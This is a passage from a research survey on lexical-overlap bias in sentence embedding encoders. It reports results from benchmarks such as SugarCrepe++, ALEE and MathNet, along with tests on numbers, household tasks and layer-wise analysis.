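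The ChatGPT paraphrases share far fewer words with their sources, so here the foil is usually the near-copy. Accuracy fell to 32.6 percent for komninos, and even sentence-t5-large got almost one in five triplets wrong. Six of the 29 encoders scored below 50 percent, so they placed the foil closer to the source than the paraphrase more often than not. LaBSE, which was trained to match sentences with their translations, had the highest accuracy on the PAWS triplets but ranked near the middle of the bottom half on these.

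The 29 encoders' ranking on this test agrees only moderately with their ranking on MTEB, a general benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.54. cde-small-v1 was the best of the group on MTEB but came 19th here, while sentence-t5-large was 16th on MTEB and first here. A developer who picked an encoder by its MTEB score in 2024 could easily have picked one with a strong structural bias.

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) applies the same design to opinions. It pairs a statement with one that expresses the same opinion in different words and one that reuses its vocabulary to take the opposite side. Sentence-T5-XL, a larger relative of Li and colleagues' best encoder, found the matching opinion in 65.2 percent of ordinary cases, averaged over 11 datasets, but in only 48.3 percent of 875 such triplets. The task requires more than recognizing the same meaning, because two people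 can share an opinion without saying the same thing. Still, the drop suggests that much of the encoder's apparent success on ordinary data came from shared vocabulary.

### Swapped words and replaced words

An older test, from *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024), separates foils that rearrange words from foils that introduce a new one. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues started with image captions that each already had a foil. A language model, Mistral 7B, wrote a paraphrase of every true caption, a second instance of the model checked it, and two experts corrected the remaining errors. Each of the resulting 4,757 triplets contains two equivalent captions, P₁ and P₂, and a foil, N, that closely resembles P₁.

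In 245 triplets, the foil swaps two objects:

- P₁: "A street light in front of a colorful train on a bridge."
- P₂ describes the same arrangement but mentions the train first.
- N: "A colorful train in front of a street light on a bridge."

In another 666, it moves a property from one object to another:

- P₁: "There are two electronic devices on top of the laptop."
- P₂ turns the sentence around and puts the laptop underneath both of them.
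- N: "There are electronic devices on top of the two laptops."

The remaining foils replace an object, a property or a relation. A kitchen's "sink" becomes a "stove", "hard luggage" becomes "soft luggage", or the right side of a photograph becomes the left.

The scoring rule is stricter than triplet accuracy, because each paraphrase has to serve as the source once. A triplet counts as correct only if

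cos(**P₁**, **P₂**) > cos(**P₁**, **N**) and cos(**P₁**, **P₂**) > cos(**P₂**, **N**)

The two paraphrases must score as more similar to each other than either does to the third caption. Random scores achieve this one time in three. Four graduate students each saw 150 triplets and picked out the caption with a different meaning. They were right 96.4 percent of the time on average.

The table gives accuracy in percent for encoders that work with text alone. The average weights the five kinds of foil equally.

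| Encoder | Objects swapped | Properties swapped | Object replaced | Property replaced | Relation replaced | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 14.3 | 22.5 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 63.9 | 51.9 |
| BGE-base | 17.1 | 25.2 | 93.8 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 58.2 |
| all-RoBERTa-large | 42.0 | 45.2 | 94.6 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 66.3 |
| Sentence-T5-XL | 47.4 | 49.3 | 91.0 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 67.7 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 37.8 | 96.7 | 87.1 | 80.5 | 67.1 |
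| Angle-Llama-7B | 38.0 | 45.8 | 95.2 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 69.0 |
| People | 96.7 | 93.3 | 97.0 | 98.3 | 96.7 | 96.4 |

Encoders are nearly as good as people at telling a paraphrase from a near-copy that names a different object. When the near-copy instead swaps the positions of the same objects, 11 of the 16 encoders that Dumpala and colleagues tested did worse than random scores would. This matches Nikolaev and Padó's results on template sentences, where the cosine depended heavily on the choice of nouns and hardly at all on their roles. Results for near-copies that replace a property or relation fall in between, as expected if encoders give adjectives and prepositions less weight than nouns.

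Instructor, one of the 16 encoders, accepts a written instruction with each text. An instruction to represent the sentence "for spatial semantics" raised its average only from 59.4 to 60.4, and its accuracy on swapped objects fell from 26.5 to 22.9.

Some triplets are open to dispute. One source caption describes a black and white photograph of schoolchildren that is out of focus on the right. The paraphrase leaves out "black and white", while the foil keeps it but changes right to left. Only the paraphrase is true of the picture, but an encoder that ranked the foil closer would do so partly because the paraphrase omits that detail.

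The captions also come from MS-COCO, a widely used collection of captioned images. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that many image-and-text models train on MS-COCO and may have seen the test material. The same could be true of text encoders trained on caption pairs. Such exposure would inflate scores, so it can't explain the failures on swapped objects. Researchers still use the test to track training. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) applies the same rule to CLIP's text encoder at successive stages of training, after adding a loss that pulls paraphrased captions together.

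### When the source is in another language

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extends Sentence Smith to more than 275 languages. An earlier cross-lingual test from the same group, *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025), requires an encoder to find a sentence's true translation among four distractors written by a language model. ALEE replaces the language model with edits to AMR graphs.

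The test edits only the English sentence and uses its translation as the source. For example, the English sentence "The doctor believes the treatment works" translates to "Il miedi crei che la terapia funcziuna" in Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh spoken in Switzerland. The foil is "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". An encoder is right if it places the Sursilvan sentence closer to the original English than to the foil. The test therefore works for any language with English translations and doesn't need a parser for that language.

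The Sursilvan sentence shares almost no words with either English sentence, so the foil no longer benefits from lexical overlap with the source. An encoder that misses the edit therefore scores near 50 percent instead of far below it. ALEE thus tests whether an encoder detects a change of meaning, but gives little information about how strongly shared words affect the encoder's scores.

Michail and colleagues used three collections of translations, with 200, 61 and 275 languages. They dropped underspecification and kept the other four edits. The table shows triplet accuracy in percent, averaged over all languages and the 17 encoders they tested.

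| Edit | 200 languages | 61 languages | 275 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 83.7 | 84.1 | 76.8 |
| Antonym | 79.9 | 83.1 | 70.3 |
| Hypernym | 79.2 | 83.2 | 70.8 |
| Role swap | 78.6 | 80.7 | 71.1 |

The differences between the columns mostly reflect the choice of languages. The collections with 200 and 275 languages include many that are rare online, and accuracy rises with the amount of text available in a language (rank correlation 0.77 in the 200-language collection). The best encoders were Multilingual E5-instruct (84 to 91 percent, depending on the collection) and LaBSE (82 to 92 percent). The larger Qwen3 encoders did not beat them, even though the Qwen3 models, like E5-instruct, received an instruction to "represent every detail of this text to avoid matching to hard negatives".

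#### Longer texts

Two of the collections contain paragraphs as well as single sentences. In a paragraph, the software tries to edit the first sentence and moves to the next only if the entailment model detects no change of meaning, so only one sentence ends up different.

Accuracy fell as texts got longer. In the collection with 61 languages, it was 9.4 percent lower for medium-length texts than for the shortest third, and 15.4 percent lower for the longest third. In the collection with 275 languages, it was 16.0 percent lower for paragraphs than for sentences.

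A simplified calculation shows why a one-sentence edit is harder to detect in a longer text. Suppose a text's embedding is the average of k sentence vectors at right angles to one another, and the edit replaces one of them with a vector whose cosine with it is 0.8. The cosine between the original and the foil is then 1 − 0.2/k, which is 0.80 for one sentence and 0.96 for five. The translation's embedding never exactly matches the original's, so as the foil gets closer to the original, small mismatches in the unedited sentences are enough to decide whether the translation or the foil scores higher. Real encoders let sentences influence one another, but the same dilution should affect any fixed-length vector as the text gets longer. In search systems that store documents paragraph by paragraph, reversing a single claim may barely change the paragraph's embedding.

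### Is negation hard or easy?

The two studies seem to contradict each other about negation. Li and colleagues concluded that encoders handle negation and antonyms poorly, and reported figures of 31.0 percent for antonyms, 29.2 percent for negation, 20.8 percent for role swaps, 10.3 percent for underspecification and 8.7 percent for hypernyms. Michail and colleagues found negation the easiest edit in all three collections.

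Much of the conflict comes from how one reads the first set of figures. Li and colleagues' table presents them as the percentage of cases in which each kind of foil confuses an encoder. They must instead be shares of all errors, because the five figures add up to 100 and the text describes hypernyms as causing about 9 percent of the confusions. These shares depend on how common each edit is. Negations and antonyms make up two thirds of the triplets, so they would account for two thirds of the errors even if all edits were equally hard.

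The error rate for each edit corrects for this. It is the edit's share of the errors divided by its share of the triplets, multiplied by the overall error rate. The ChatGPT paraphrases account for about 97 percent of the errors, so the figures for that set can be used for both. The overall error rate in that set is 41.7 percent.

| Edit | Share of errors | Share of triplets | Estimated error rate |
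|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 29.2% | 36.5% | 33% |
| Antonym | 31.0% | 30.4% | 42% |
| Hypernym | 8.7% | 8.2% | 44% |
| Underspecification | 10.3% | 9.6% | 45% |
| Role swap | 20.8% | 15.3% | 57% |

By this estimate, encoders also make the fewest errors on negation in Sentence Smith, so the two studies do agree on this. Encoders make the most errors on role swap.

Sentence Smith and ALEE still differ over role swaps. These are clearly the hardest edit in Sentence Smith, but in ALEE they are only slightly harder than antonyms and hypernyms in two collections and no harder in the third. The most likely reason is the language of the source. A role swap keeps nearly every word, so with an English source it gives the foil the largest possible advantage in word overlap, and a source in another language removes that advantage. The edits also differ slightly, since Sentence Smith swaps any two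 nodes of the graph, while ALEE swaps only the one who acts and the one acted on.

The results also depend on which encoders are tested. LaBSE, the only encoder in both studies, ranked 55.3 percent of the ChatGPT triplets correctly and between 82 and 92 percent of ALEE's, probably because ALEE resembles the translation matching LaBSE was trained for. Negation is the easiest edit on average, but not for every encoder. It is not LaBSE's easiest edit in any of the three collections, and it is the hardest in the one with 275 languages. In the collection with 61 languages, negation was easiest for only nine of the 17 encoders.

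An error rate of 33 percent is still high for the easiest foils, those made by negation, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose encoders fail a simple English example of negation. Encoders may also pass these tests by using a shortcut. Adding a negation usually adds a word such as "not", so an encoder could simply push apart any two texts of which only one contains such a word. The benchmark in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* (2022) prevents this with 3,152 test items in which a negated antonym keeps the meaning, as in "I am not guilty" and "I am innocent". Most models built to recognise paraphrases did only moderately well on it.

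### Odd foils and what the filters remove

Editing a graph can produce strange sentences. In one ALEE example, the original sentence describes a research team looking for an effect of tidal forces between two galaxies' dark matter. After the role swap, the effects are "caused by the team forcing the dark matter of the galaxy to darken". Both teams of researchers regard such foils as valid because the meaning has certainly changed. But an encoder may give a garbled sentence a low score because it is garbled, even if the encoder doesn't represent who did what to whom.

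The parser and the generator also introduce changes that no rule asked for. AMR graphs do not record tense, so "is not known" can become "was known". In Sentence Smith's data, the minister David Willetts became "David Blankts" and the village of Klingau became "Klonau". In ALEE's 200-language collection, the median length fell from 24 tokens for the English originals to 20 for the foils. These changes move the foil further from its source and make the right answer easier to find, so both tests probably overstate how well encoders detect the edit itself. Neither study scores sentences that went through the parser and generator unedited, which would show the size of this effect.

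Sentence Smith then filters the foils, keeping only clear contradictions. This favours negations and antonyms and removes most of the subtler changes. The few underspecified foils that survive are unusual. One was made from "The reason for the crash is not known" by deleting the negation node, so it belongs with the polarity changes despite its label.

ALEE's filter is looser. It rejects a foil if each sentence follows from the other, or if the probability that either one follows from the other exceeds 0.8. This accepts foils that are merely different, but it tends to reject hypernyms. "The penguin is swimming" implies "The bird is swimming", so the second rule should reject an ordinary hypernym foil. Of 1,012 English sentences in the 200-language collection, 558 yielded a usable negation and only 216 a usable hypernym. Michail and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, and say that these rules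 worked best in practice for removing false foils. The hypernym results in both studies therefore describe an unusual minority of hypernyms.

Li and colleagues tested how much the filter affects the ranking of encoders. They built a second set from the ChatGPT paraphrases, with foils to which the entailment model gave a 50 to 80 percent probability of being neutral, so no triplet appears in both sets. Average accuracy fell from 58.3 to 55.1 percent. Sentence-t5-large again came first, and the two rankings of the 29 encoders had a correlation of 0.91.

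## Tests on measurements, mathematics problems and household tasks

Sentence Smith and ALEE use an entailment model to decide whether an edit has changed a sentence's meaning, and STS sets rely on human raters. In some subjects, facts outside language determine the right answer. One meter equals 100 centimeters, two equations either have the same solutions or they don't, and heating a plate is a different task from cooling it.

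### Measurements

Opitz and Michail embedded short phrases for length, mass, volume and time, such as "5 meters", and checked whether closer quantities had higher cosine similarities. The numbers ranged from 0 to 10, from 0 to 1,000, up to 100,000 and from −100 to 100, and one further set was in scientific notation.

They scored each encoder with Kendall's τ, which counts comparisons. If "2 meters" has a higher cosine with "2.5 meters" than with "7 meters", that comparison is correct. With C correct and D incorrect comparisons,

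τ = 100 · (C − D) / (C + D)

so a perfect order scores 100 and a random one about 0. The 24 encoders averaged 35.8, which means that they got about 68 percent of the comparisons right. The best, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, reached 50.3, or about 75 percent. The 2021 encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 came third with 43.2, ahead of all the encoders built from large language models, and Google's EmbeddingGemma came last with 25.4.

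When the cosines are plotted on a grid with the quantities from 0 to 10 along both sides, they should rise smoothly towards the diagonal, where each quantity is compared with itself. For all-mpnet-base-v2 and the smallest Qwen3 encoder, the grid looks more like a checkerboard, because whole numbers have higher cosines with other whole numbers, and decimals with other decimals. Both encoders placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", although 2.5 meters is five meters from the first length and half a meter from the second. As strings, "2.5" and "7.5" differ by one character, while turning "2.5" into "3" takes three changes.

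The encoders were also unreliable on unit conversions. The cosine between a quantity and its equivalent in another unit should stay near 1, but it did not for any pair of units. The highest value was about 0.9, for seconds and milliseconds with Qwen. The Qwen encoder also scored "one liter" as highly similar to both "0 liters" and "1 liter".

To measure how much the spelling of a number matters, Opitz and Michail drew 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. They compared the cosine of each pair with the number of single-character edits that turn one number into the other, and with the numerical difference. The table gives Kendall's τ for both comparisons, first over all pairs and then over pairs of whole numbers.

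| Encoder | All pairs: spelling | All pairs: value | Whole numbers: spelling | Whole numbers: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | 51.6 | 3.3 | 44.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 47.6 | 11.7 | 50.8 | 25.2 |
| LaBSE | 39.6 | 18.1 | 48.7 | 24.4 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 41.9 | 36.2 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 21.0 | 28.1 | 44.2 | 39.0 |

Over all pairs, the cosines of 19 of the 24 encoders correlated more strongly with similarity in the numbers' spelling, measured in characters or in tokens, than with closeness in value. For some the difference was tiny. Mixing whole numbers with five-place decimals also favours spelling, because the two formats look so different. But when both numbers were whole, the correlation with spelling was still stronger for all 24 encoders. Spelling and value overlap somewhat, since 512 and 513 are close in both, so part of the correlation with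 value may come from shared digits.

Cosine similarity weights all dimensions equally, which might hide information about quantity. Opitz and Michail tested this with a linear probe, a regression that learns from examples how much weight to give to the difference in each dimension. On phrases not used in training, the average τ rose only from 33.4 to 36.4, and no encoder exceeded 52. The encoder e5-large-v2 gained the most, at 12.3 points.

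They concluded that poor weighting does not explain the errors. But the probe made five encoders worse, which suggests that it partly overfitted its training phrases, so a better method might recover more. The result still contrasts with STS3k, where Yamauchi and Aizawa's linear layer brought an encoder close to human ratings. Information about who did what seems easier to recover from an embedding than information about quantities.

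#### Numbers inside sentences

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, found a similar weakness in full sentences. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives an investor a 20 percent stake and the other a 5 percent stake. Thirteen encoders chose the right answer 54 percent of the time on average, while guessing would give 50 percent. They scored highest, at 62 percent, on numbers such as 0.8, and scored at chance on four-digit numbers.

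This test shows that the embeddings contain little usable information about the numbers, so they have little to counteract any misleading effect of shared words. It does not show that shared words skew the scores toward the wrong answer, because both answers share equally many words with the question. The encoders also did markedly better on questions asking for more than some amount than on questions asking for less. An encoder that always preferred the larger number would produce this pattern.

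Encoders distinguish numbers less clearly when other words surround them. In sentences about one shareholder's stake, changing the stake from one whole number to the next left the cosine similarity from Qwen3-Embedding-8B close to 1. The same encoder separated the bare numbers more clearly, and most encoders did better on questions shortened to "Which number is above 200?". The surrounding words dilute the number's effect on the embedding, just as the rest of a paragraph makes a one-sentence edit hard to detect.

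One remedy is to give numbers more weight. In *NumColBERT*, Fujimaki and Kato (2026) did this for a search model that keeps a vector for every token. They also trained the model to separate documents that meet a numerical condition from those that violate it.

Whether similarity should reflect quantity depends on the use. Opitz and Michail point out that matching by spelling helps with product codes, dates and version numbers. But an encoder intended to measure meaning should place "2 kilometers" closer to "2000 meters" than to "2 meters".

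### Disguised mathematics problems

Equivalent mathematics problems can look different. The equation x² + y² = 1 describes the same circle as √(a² + b²) = 1, while x + y = 1 looks similar to the first equation but describes a line. *MathNet* (Alshammari, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a collection of 30,676 mathematical olympiad problems from the official booklets of 47 countries.

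Part of the collection tests search. For each of about 15,000 problems, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote three foils and three reformulations, which were disguised lightly, moderately and heavily. Two language models then checked whether the pairs were equivalent, and the team kept only the pairs on which both agreed.

One problem is to find every positive integer n such that, for each divisor d of n, d + 1 is either prime or another divisor of n. The easy version mostly renames the letters. The medium version replaces "prime" with having exactly two divisors, and writes divisibility as a remainder of 0. The hard version turns the problem into one about a theater manager who arranges n seats in rows. The foil is a different problem because it changes the conditions on d, but it otherwise keeps the original sentence.

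The encoder receives an original problem and searches a collection of 117,088 original problems and variants for one particular reformulation of it. The table shows the percentage of searches in which that reformulation ranked first or in the top ten.

| Encoder | Easy: first | Easy: top ten | Medium: first | Medium: top ten | Hard: first | Hard: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-001 | 11.4 | 96.9 | 2.5 | 91.6 | 0.01 | 53.7 |
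| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 14.8 | 92.1 | 2.9 | 87.2 | 0.01 | 36.9 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 6.8 | 86.9 | 1.6 | 81.9 | 0.00 | 15.6 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 6.8 | 91.1 | 1.3 | 65.5 | 0.00 | 5.7 |

Alshammari and colleagues conclude that encoders rely on surface overlap, such as the word "triangle", rather than on the mathematics. The figures alone cannot establish this, because they don't show what the encoders ranked first instead.

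Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, tested this on 500 of the problems, searching with Google's gemini-embedding-001 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The easy reformulation ranked first for 12.2 percent of problems with Google's encoder and 8.6 percent with Qwen's, and the hard one never ranked first. They write in the abstract that the correct item is "nearly always" in the top ten, but this holds only for the easy reformulation, at 97.6 percent with Google's encoder and 95.2 percent with Qwen's. The hard one was in the top ten for 55.4 and 21.0 percent of problems, respectively.

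For every miss, Rashid and Kellis scored how close the wording of the winning item and of the correct item was to the query, averaging word overlap, edit distance and similarity of length. The winning item's wording was closer in 95.2 to 99.8 percent of misses, depending on the encoder and the tier.

#### The flipped inequality

One query shows how this happens. It asks for which positive integers n the inequality

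√(x − 1) + √(x − 2) + … + √(x − n) < x

holds for every real number x ≥ n. The answer is 1 and 2. The easy reformulation says the same thing with a summation sign and with m in place of n. The top of the ranking was as follows.

| Rank | Cosine | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.860 | foil: the same text with < changed to > |
| 2 | 0.840 | foil: the sum replaced with a product |
| 3 | 0.831 | medium reformulation |
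| 4 | 0.821 | easy reformulation, the one that counts as correct |
| 5 | 0.816 | foil: cube roots in place of square roots |
| 6–10 | 0.75–0.79 | unrelated problems |

The top-ranked problem differs from the query by one character but has no solution. For any fixed n, its left side grows only about as fast as √x, so it eventually falls below x. The problem's cosine similarity to the query is 0.039 higher than that of the correct reformulation. The ranking evidently reflects some of the mathematics, since two reformulations outrank every unrelated problem, but the hard reformulation is missing from the top ten.

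#### How much of the failure the test builds in

The zero at the hard tier is less bad than it looks, because all 500 queries search the same collection at both tiers. Each query's first-ranked item is therefore the same at both, and only the item that counts as correct changes. Rashid and Kellis's counts of hits and misses show what ranked first.

| First-ranked item | gemini-embedding-001 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
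|---|---|---|
| Easy reformulation | 61 | 43 |
| Medium reformulation | 13 | 7 |
| Hard reformulation | 0 | 0 |
| Foil of the same problem | 420 | 446 |
| Anything else | 6 | 4 |

For 74 problems, the item that Google's encoder ranked first was a true reformulation that counts as wrong at the hard tier. The same happened for 50 problems with Qwen's encoder. If any reformulation counted as correct, Google's encoder would score 14.8 percent and Qwen's 10.0 percent. Even an ideal encoder could not score 100 percent at all three tiers, because only one of three equally correct items can come first.

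The foils raise a more serious objection. Gemini was told to make them look deceptively similar to the original, and the collection holds about three for every problem. Few real collections contain an altered version of each entry. The 420 and 446 wins for foils therefore show what an encoder does when such a version exists, but they are weak evidence of how often a mathematician's search would go wrong.

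This objection mostly does not apply to the top-ten figures. Only about five items in the collection have a built-in advantage over a problem's hard reformulation, namely its three foils and two easier reformulations. When the hard reformulation misses the top ten, about five or more unrelated items must therefore rank above it. This happened for 44.6 percent of problems with Google's encoder and 79.0 percent with Qwen's, so these encoders often place a hard reformulation, such as a problem rewritten as a story about theater seats, far from the original even without planted near-copies.

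*Does My Embedding Reflect That $A = B$?* (2026) reports a similar result on a separate collection of equivalent mathematical statements that share little wording, mixed with distractors that are worded similarly. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the equivalent statement 16th on average.

### Household tasks

Rashid and Kellis's second test uses records of household chores from *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Kohar and Krishnan, 2025). In these chores, the procedure matters and the objects can vary. For example, a software agent that has cleaned an apple and put it in a cabinet could reuse that record to clean a salt shaker and put it in a drawer, if its search system classed the two as the same procedure.

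The 336 records come from ALFWorld, a simulated home where an agent acts through text. Each record has an instruction and a list of steps for one of six types of task, such as heating something and putting it away or examining something under a lamp.

Kohar and Krishnan first tested the encoder MiniLM on a smaller set of 78 records. When the records listed only actions, searches had a mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for how high the relevant records rank) of 0.756 for tasks with familiar objects and 0.488 for tasks with unfamiliar ones. When a language model had first summarised each record without naming the objects, the score fell less, from 0.754 to 0.671. This suggests that object names interfered with retrieval, although each figure comes from only 18 searches.

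Kohar and Krishnan also argue that encoders treat a procedure as an unordered bag of words, because average pooling discards the sequence. None of the experiments changes the order of the steps, so they do not test this claim.

Rashid and Kellis labelled every record by type of task and ran 118 searches, 40 of them from Kohar and Krishnan's set. They scored the first result in three ways. The loosest counts any record of the same type as correct. The next also requires a different object, and the strictest also requires a different container or surface. The table gives the percentage of first results that were correct and the percentage expected from a random choice.

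| What counts as correct | Chance | Qwen | Google | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of task | 16.9 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 50.0 |
| Same type, different object | 15.3 | 17.8 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| Same type, different object and container | 14.1 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

Rashid and Kellis read the last row as evidence that the encoders are biased against matching procedures when the object names differ. MiniLM's shortfall from chance is probably real, but Qwen's 11.0 percent is 13 correct results where chance predicts about 17, a difference that luck could easily produce.

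The stricter rules also count some sensible results as wrong. For the request to place a remote control on the sofa, they reject a record about putting a remote control in an armchair. If only the object has to differ, they accept one about putting a newspaper on the sofa. Most people would find the armchair record at least as useful. Together, the first two rows show that Qwen's first result had the right type of task and the same object in 57.6 percent of searches. The second rule counts these results as misses, even though they don't show confusion about meaning.

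The clearest errors are the searches in which the first record showed a different kind of task, which happened in about a quarter of searches for Qwen and Google and half for MiniLM. The low scores in the other rows mainly show that encoders rank records with matching objects higher, as one would expect from encoders that weight nouns heavily. This is a fault only if the user wants the procedure regardless of the object.

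### A reranker that uses only wording

Rashid and Kellis also reordered each top ten with a deliberately crude tool, the same average of word overlap, edit distance and similarity of length that they used to analyse the misses. It knows nothing about meaning. They measured its effect as a share of the recoverable gap, where "first" is the percentage of searches with the correct item in first place:

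share = (first after reranking − first before) / (top ten − first before)

A value of 100 percent means that reranking moved every correct item in the top ten to first place. Negative values mean that reranking made the results worse.

In the easy tier of the mathematics test, the lexical reranker widened the gap by 9.1 percent with Google's encoder and 4.8 percent with Qwen's, cutting the share of correct first results to about 4.4 percent in both cases. It made no difference in the hard tier. On the household tasks, under the rule that requires a different object, it closed 25.9 percent of the gap with Qwen's encoder, 36.4 percent with Google's and 32.1 percent with MiniLM.

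The sign changes because only the mathematics test had its wording deliberately arranged. Gemini wrote the reformulations to avoid the original wording and the foils to keep it, so shared wording points to the wrong item. In the household records, shared wording is a useful clue to the procedure, because a request to heat something usually shares the verb "heat" with records of heating. On Kohar and Krishnan's 40 searches, a reranker that compared only verbs reproduced most of the gain, while one that compared only the other content words closed between 0 and 12.5 percent of the gap.

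Rashid and Kellis therefore propose the reranker as a quick check on any test of search by meaning. If it improves the results, shared words point towards the right answers, and a high score may depend heavily on them. If it makes the results worse, shared words point away from the right answers. Averaged word vectors serve as a similar check in Sentence Smith, where they did well on the PAWS triplets and badly on those with ChatGPT paraphrases.

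The check is sensible, but so far the evidence for it comes from only two collections. The household comparison is also confounded, because the encoders embedded each record with all its steps, while the reranker compared the request only with the record's short task description. Some of the reranker's gain may come from ignoring the steps.

### Letting a language model choose from the top ten

Three language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose from the same top ten lists. Each model read the query and all ten candidates together before picking one, so it could compare the texts directly, as a pairwise model does. The table gives the percentage of the recoverable gap that each model closed.

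| Task | Encoder that supplied the list | Gemini | GLM | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hard | Google | 44.4 | 10.5 | 5.4 |
| Mathematics, hard | Qwen | 41.0 | 18.1 | 6.7 |
| Household, different object | Google | 45.5 | 75.8 | 43.9 |
| Household, different object | Qwen | 42.6 | 68.5 | 46.3 |

All three models improved on the encoder's order, but the gains varied too much for a single figure to describe the method. Haiku was the best of the three on easy mathematics problems, closing 58.1 percent of the gap on Google's list and 63.3 percent on Qwen's. It was the worst on hard ones. The share of the gap closed can also make a gain look larger than it is. Gemini closed 41.0 percent of the gap on Qwen's hard list, but this raised the share of correct first results only from 0 to about 9 percent, because the encoder had left the right item out of the top ten in 79 percent of cases.

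The drop in Haiku's results may reflect the test's design rather than a poor understanding of disguised problems. The instructions said that exactly one candidate used the same method as the query, but the list usually also contained an easy and a medium reformulation, and choosing either of those at the hard tier counted as a miss. A model that is good at spotting equivalent problems could therefore do worse at the hard tier by choosing the most obvious one.

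Gemini's results with step-by-step reasoning fit this explanation. Reasoning roughly doubled its gains on the easy tier, to 44.7 and 55.4 percent, and roughly halved them on the hard tier. Rashid and Kellis noticed that Gemini sometimes chose a candidate that it had called a direct restatement of the query.

The household scores have the same flaw. The models were told to ignore the object, but a record counted as correct only if it involved a different object. Between 72 and 88 percent of the models' misses were records with the right procedure but the same object. The gains in the table therefore probably understate how well the models recognised procedures.

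Memorisation may have inflated other gains. Famous olympiad problems are widely available online, and a language model may recognise them without working out why two versions are equivalent. At the hard tier, Gemini's gain on Google's list was 19.8 points larger for problems from well-known competitions than for the rest. The other five combinations of language model and encoder showed differences in the same direction, but each could be due to chance. Gemini models also wrote the reformulations, which may have made them easier for another Gemini model to recognise.

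Alshammari and colleagues tested whether seven language models solve a new problem better after seeing a related one with its solution. Human graders gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 84.8 percent without help, 89.5 percent with a related problem found by an encoder, and 97.3 percent with one chosen by experts. The test had only 35 problems, so most of these differences are within the margin of error. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse with the experts' choice than without help.

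Rashid and Kellis ran a larger version of the test with 210 problems and a different DeepSeek model. Accuracy was between 67 and 70 percent whether the model received an equivalent problem with its solution, a misleading near-copy or no added problem. The model solved nearly every problem that it finished within its length limit, which left little room for an added problem to help. A weaker solver, or a task where the answer exists only in the retrieved text, would depend much more on which item ranked first.

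## Where in the network the bias appears

The tests so far score only a model's final vector. But a language model builds that vector over dozens of layers, and researchers can extract and pool the token vectors from each layer in the same way. Scoring every layer shows how early shared words begin to distort the similarity scores, and whether later layers correct the distortion.

### Every layer as an embedding

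Rizwan and colleagues treated each layer of six models as a separate encoder. Four were ordinary language models: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each before and after training to follow instructions. The other two, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, are dedicated encoders. A layer's success rate is the share of triplets in which the source and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the foil, the strict rule that Dumpala and colleagues used for SugarCrepe++.

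The team measured closeness by the straight-line distance d between two vectors scaled to length 1. Since d² = 2 − 2cos, ranking by distance gives the same order as ranking by cosine similarity.

The triplets came from SugarCrepe++ captions and from CounterFact, a collection of unfinished factual statements. In one CounterFact triplet, the source is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to", and the foil is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The team ran 125,000 such comparisons on 5,000 facts.

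Both dedicated encoders were almost perfect on CounterFact, but this is weak evidence that shared words don't mislead them, because the paraphrase keeps the person's name and the foil replaces it with another. In the Fleming example, the paraphrase has a higher lexical overlap with the source than the foil does (0.43 against 0.25), so a program that only counted shared words would also get it right.

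SugarCrepe++ was much harder for the same two encoders. They did best when the foil changed the caption's main object and poorly when it changed only an attribute or a relation, such as open pizza boxes becoming closed, or a motorcycle parked outside a building instead of inside. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that contrastive training rewards detecting whichever difference is easiest to spot, usually a different entity.

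The errors occur at every depth, but become less frequent towards the top of the network. Up to about the middle layer, the language models' success rates were nearly the same before and after instruction training. Above that, success rates rose faster from layer to layer in the instruction-trained versions, though these still failed often on SugarCrepe++. This suggests that a model acquires much of the bias while learning to predict the next word, and that later training mostly adjusts the upper layers.

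In the ordinary language models, which were not trained for similarity, averaging the token vectors generally gave higher success rates than taking the last token's vector, even though averaging discards their order. The gap was clear on CounterFact and small on SugarCrepe++. Averaging probably works better because the last token's vector serves mainly to predict the next word.

### The weak middle layers

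With averaging, success rates often dipped in the middle of the network before recovering, while with the last token they stagnated there. Rizwan and colleagues place this weak region at 40 to 60 percent of the network's depth.

One possible explanation is that the middle layers still hold the exact words too strongly. The team tested this with token-identity probes, simple classifiers that try to name an input token from its vector at a given layer. The probe for layer l transforms the token's vector **h** linearly and compares the result with the starting vector **e**ᵥ of every token v in the vocabulary:

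**z** = **W**ₗ**h** + **b**ₗ, score(v) = cos(**z**, **e**ᵥ)

The language model stays fixed, and training adjusts only **W**ₗ and **b**ₗ. High accuracy means the exact word is easy to read from that layer.

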